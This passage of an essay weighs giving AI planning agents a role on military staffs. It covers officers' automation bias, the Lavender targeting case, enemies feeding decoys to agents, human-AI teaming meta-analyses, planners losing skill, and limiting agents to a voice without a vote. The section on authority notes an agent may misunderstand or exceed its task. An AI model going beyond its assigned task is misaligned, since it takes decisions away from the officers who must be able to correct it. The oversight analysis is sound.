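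The preparation can also distort the choice, because planning software favours whatever people can count. Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, argues that this will lead forces towards attrition. Destroyed vehicles are easy to model, but a manoeuvre meant to panic an enemy commander is harder because it depends on psychology. Layton suggests that Ukraine's growing use of such software may have contributed to the static fighting of 2023, though he calls this unprovable. Minefields and constant drone surveillance are simpler explanations. The concern is still reasonable, particularly where a staff compares plans mainly by their scores.

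### Officers who defer to the software

Human approval protects a headquarters only if officers are willing and able to reject a bad plan. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, reports that automation bias gets worse under pressure and stress, both of which are common in a wartime headquarters. She warns that a "human in the loop" can end up providing only the appearance of control. Well-written AI plans may make this worse, because a weak assumption is harder to find in a coherent argument, especially for an officer who did not work through the problem herself.

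*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists related risks. The way a system presents a choice can affect the decision, and the system may strengthen action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. For instance, a screen showing five possible strikes may leave out the option not to strike.

Israel's use of a targeting program called Lavender in Gaza is the clearest reported case of officers deferring to a machine. Officers had to approve each target, but Layton's RUSI article reports that they often did so after about 20 seconds, treated the program's output as equivalent to a person's, and implicitly gave it authority to decide. If the reports are right, officers came to treat Lavender as equal in capability and then ceded much of their authority to it, although no policy had made it a peer.

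A defender of treating AI agents as peers can correctly reply that officers also defer to confident human experts, and that people sometimes trust software too little. The harm from deference depends on how many bad plans reach the reviewer and how many she catches, as a hypothetical example shows.

An agent writes 100 plans, of which 97 are sound and three are flawed. The reviewer catches half the flawed plans and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones. On average she accepts 1.5 flawed plans and 92.15 sound ones, so the share of accepted plans that are flawed is

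1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 92.15) ≈ 1.6 per cent

Her review has cut the share of flawed plans from 3 per cent to 1.6, at the cost of nearly five good plans.

### When the enemy supplies the data

An enemy can attack a planning agent without touching its software by using decoy vehicles and false radio signals, if the agent treats them as real. The article in War on the Rocks warns that a headquarters that has cut its analysts may then process false information very efficiently.

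Suppose that false data leaves only 70 of the 100 plans sound, and the reviewer is exactly as good as before. She now accepts 15 flawed plans and 66.5 sound ones:

15 ÷ (15 + 66.5) ≈ 18 per cent

Almost one in five of the plans she accepts is flawed, although she is no less careful than before. She would have to catch about 29 of the 30 flawed plans to bring that share back to 1.6 per cent. If the plans also look so polished that she catches only one flawed plan in ten, the share rises to about 29 per cent.

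The reviewer might do worse than the example assumes, because she may be reading the same false reports as the agent. But in the example, the deception would also raise her rejection rate from about six plans in 100 to about 18 or 19. A headquarters that tracked this rate might notice the jump before it learned the cause, unless the reviewer had already stopped rejecting plans.

A human staff might have believed the same decoys. An agent could even help by comparing more reports than a staff has time to read. The danger of deception is greatest when every agent relies on one source, or when the headquarters cannot check that source independently. This is a reason to use separate sources and experienced analysts, whatever standing the agents have.

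### Whether people and AI do better together

Much of the case for teaming assumes that a person and an AI system together will outperform either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

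Hedges' g measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of five points. The combination of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

The results depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that the researchers describe used the same design for different tasks:

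| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as a commander does.

Results also varied by task: combinations performed worse when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to perform better when creating something (g = 0.19), though that gain was not statistically significant. Mission planning involves both, because a staff creates courses of action before anyone chooses one. This hints that teaming may be more useful for drafting than for the final choice.

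These experiments mostly predate the generative AI that planning staffs now use. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis, using AI agents to find and code new studies. Their October 2026 update covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Again, human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the wide margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so the difference does not show that teaming has become less effective.

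Results in the update were also better when people and AI divided the work than when both did all of it. That supports giving an agent a distinct job on the staff, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The researchers also checked the automated process on only 30 papers for each stage.

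For an armed force, the performance of the better partner working alone may be the wrong benchmark for a human-machine team. If law or policy requires a person to decide, the headquarters cannot choose AI alone, so the relevant question is whether officers plan better with the software than without it. Evidence from other fields suggests that, on average, they would. That evidence gives much less support to the hope, which the 97 per cent result from the DASH sprint might encourage, that adding an officer will improve a good program's plans.

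How people learn to work with AI may change these results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcomes, the human-AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone. With explanations but no feedback, it tended to do worse. This tentative finding is a problem for planners, who rarely find out whether a plan they rejected would have worked. Wargames could provide some of that feedback, but its accuracy would depend on how accurately they represent war.

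### Planners who stop planning

Officers learn to judge plans partly by writing them. If agents write most of the plans, officers will get less practice, and they may then be unable to plan when a network fails or to recognise flaws in the agents' plans when it is working. Bainbridge described the same problem among industrial operators.

The argument that relying on AI agents would erode officers' planning skills is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it from planning staffs. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their results do not show how working with AI affects learning or skills over time. Working with AI could also improve officers' skills if they see more plans in a year than they used to see in five, although reading a plan is a different kind of practice from working through the problem oneself.

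The obvious remedy is to have staffs regularly plan without software, but this uses up some of the time the software saves. It also conflicts with the case for smaller headquarters. A small staff needs experienced officers to challenge the agents, but officers gain that experience in the junior jobs that the agents would take over. An army could cut those jobs and notice no harm for years, until the last officers who had held them retired.

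### Equal voice without equal authority

One compromise is to let an agent speak as freely as any staff officer but give it no vote. It could interrupt, put an objection directly to the commander and have the staff record an answer. The plan would go ahead unless a person stopped it. This would keep the benefit that Barton and Chuprevich wanted from a machine teammate and leave the decision with someone who can be held responsible for it.

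The limit on authority has a practical justification as well as a legal one. An agent may misunderstand its task or go beyond it, and people need to keep the final decision to be able to correct this before anyone acts on the plan.

Giving an agent an equal voice also has drawbacks. If an agent raises 20 objections to a plan and the staff spends 15 minutes on each, answering them takes five hours. The headquarters would need to set a limit, such as the three most serious objections, and accept that the fourth might be the one that mattered. A fluent agent may also have more influence than its formal position suggests, as the reports about Lavender show. Officers could reduce this risk by writing down their own view before they see the agent's.

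In Layton's view, designers can and should choose how much weight people and AI each receive. A staff might give an agent's fuel calculations great weight and its estimate of enemy morale very little. The staff might also give less weight to everything the agent produces once they suspect deception.

### An assigned dissenter

In a narrower proposal, officers write the plan, and the agent's only job is to look for weak points in the plan the staff prefers and argue against it. Denzel recommends a similar arrangement with the roles reversed, in which AI produces several frameworks and planners present them to the commander with their own analysis of where each one fails.

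Having officers write the plan gives up most of the gain in speed, but it keeps them in practice and removes the temptation to accept a polished draft. If the software raises a mistaken objection, officers lose only the time needed to answer it. This arrangement also gives people and software separate tasks, which fits the tentative finding about dividing the work.

However, officers who know that the agent must object to everything may stop listening, much as crews learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. The agent should therefore be able to report that it has found nothing serious. It should also have some sources that the planners did not use, or the same false report may deceive both.

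An armed force could test this cheaply in exercises. Organisers could plant 20 flaws in a set of plans and compare how many similar staffs find with and without the agent. They would also need to count the sound plans each staff abandons, because an agent that talks officers out of good plans could look very effective if they counted only the flaws found.
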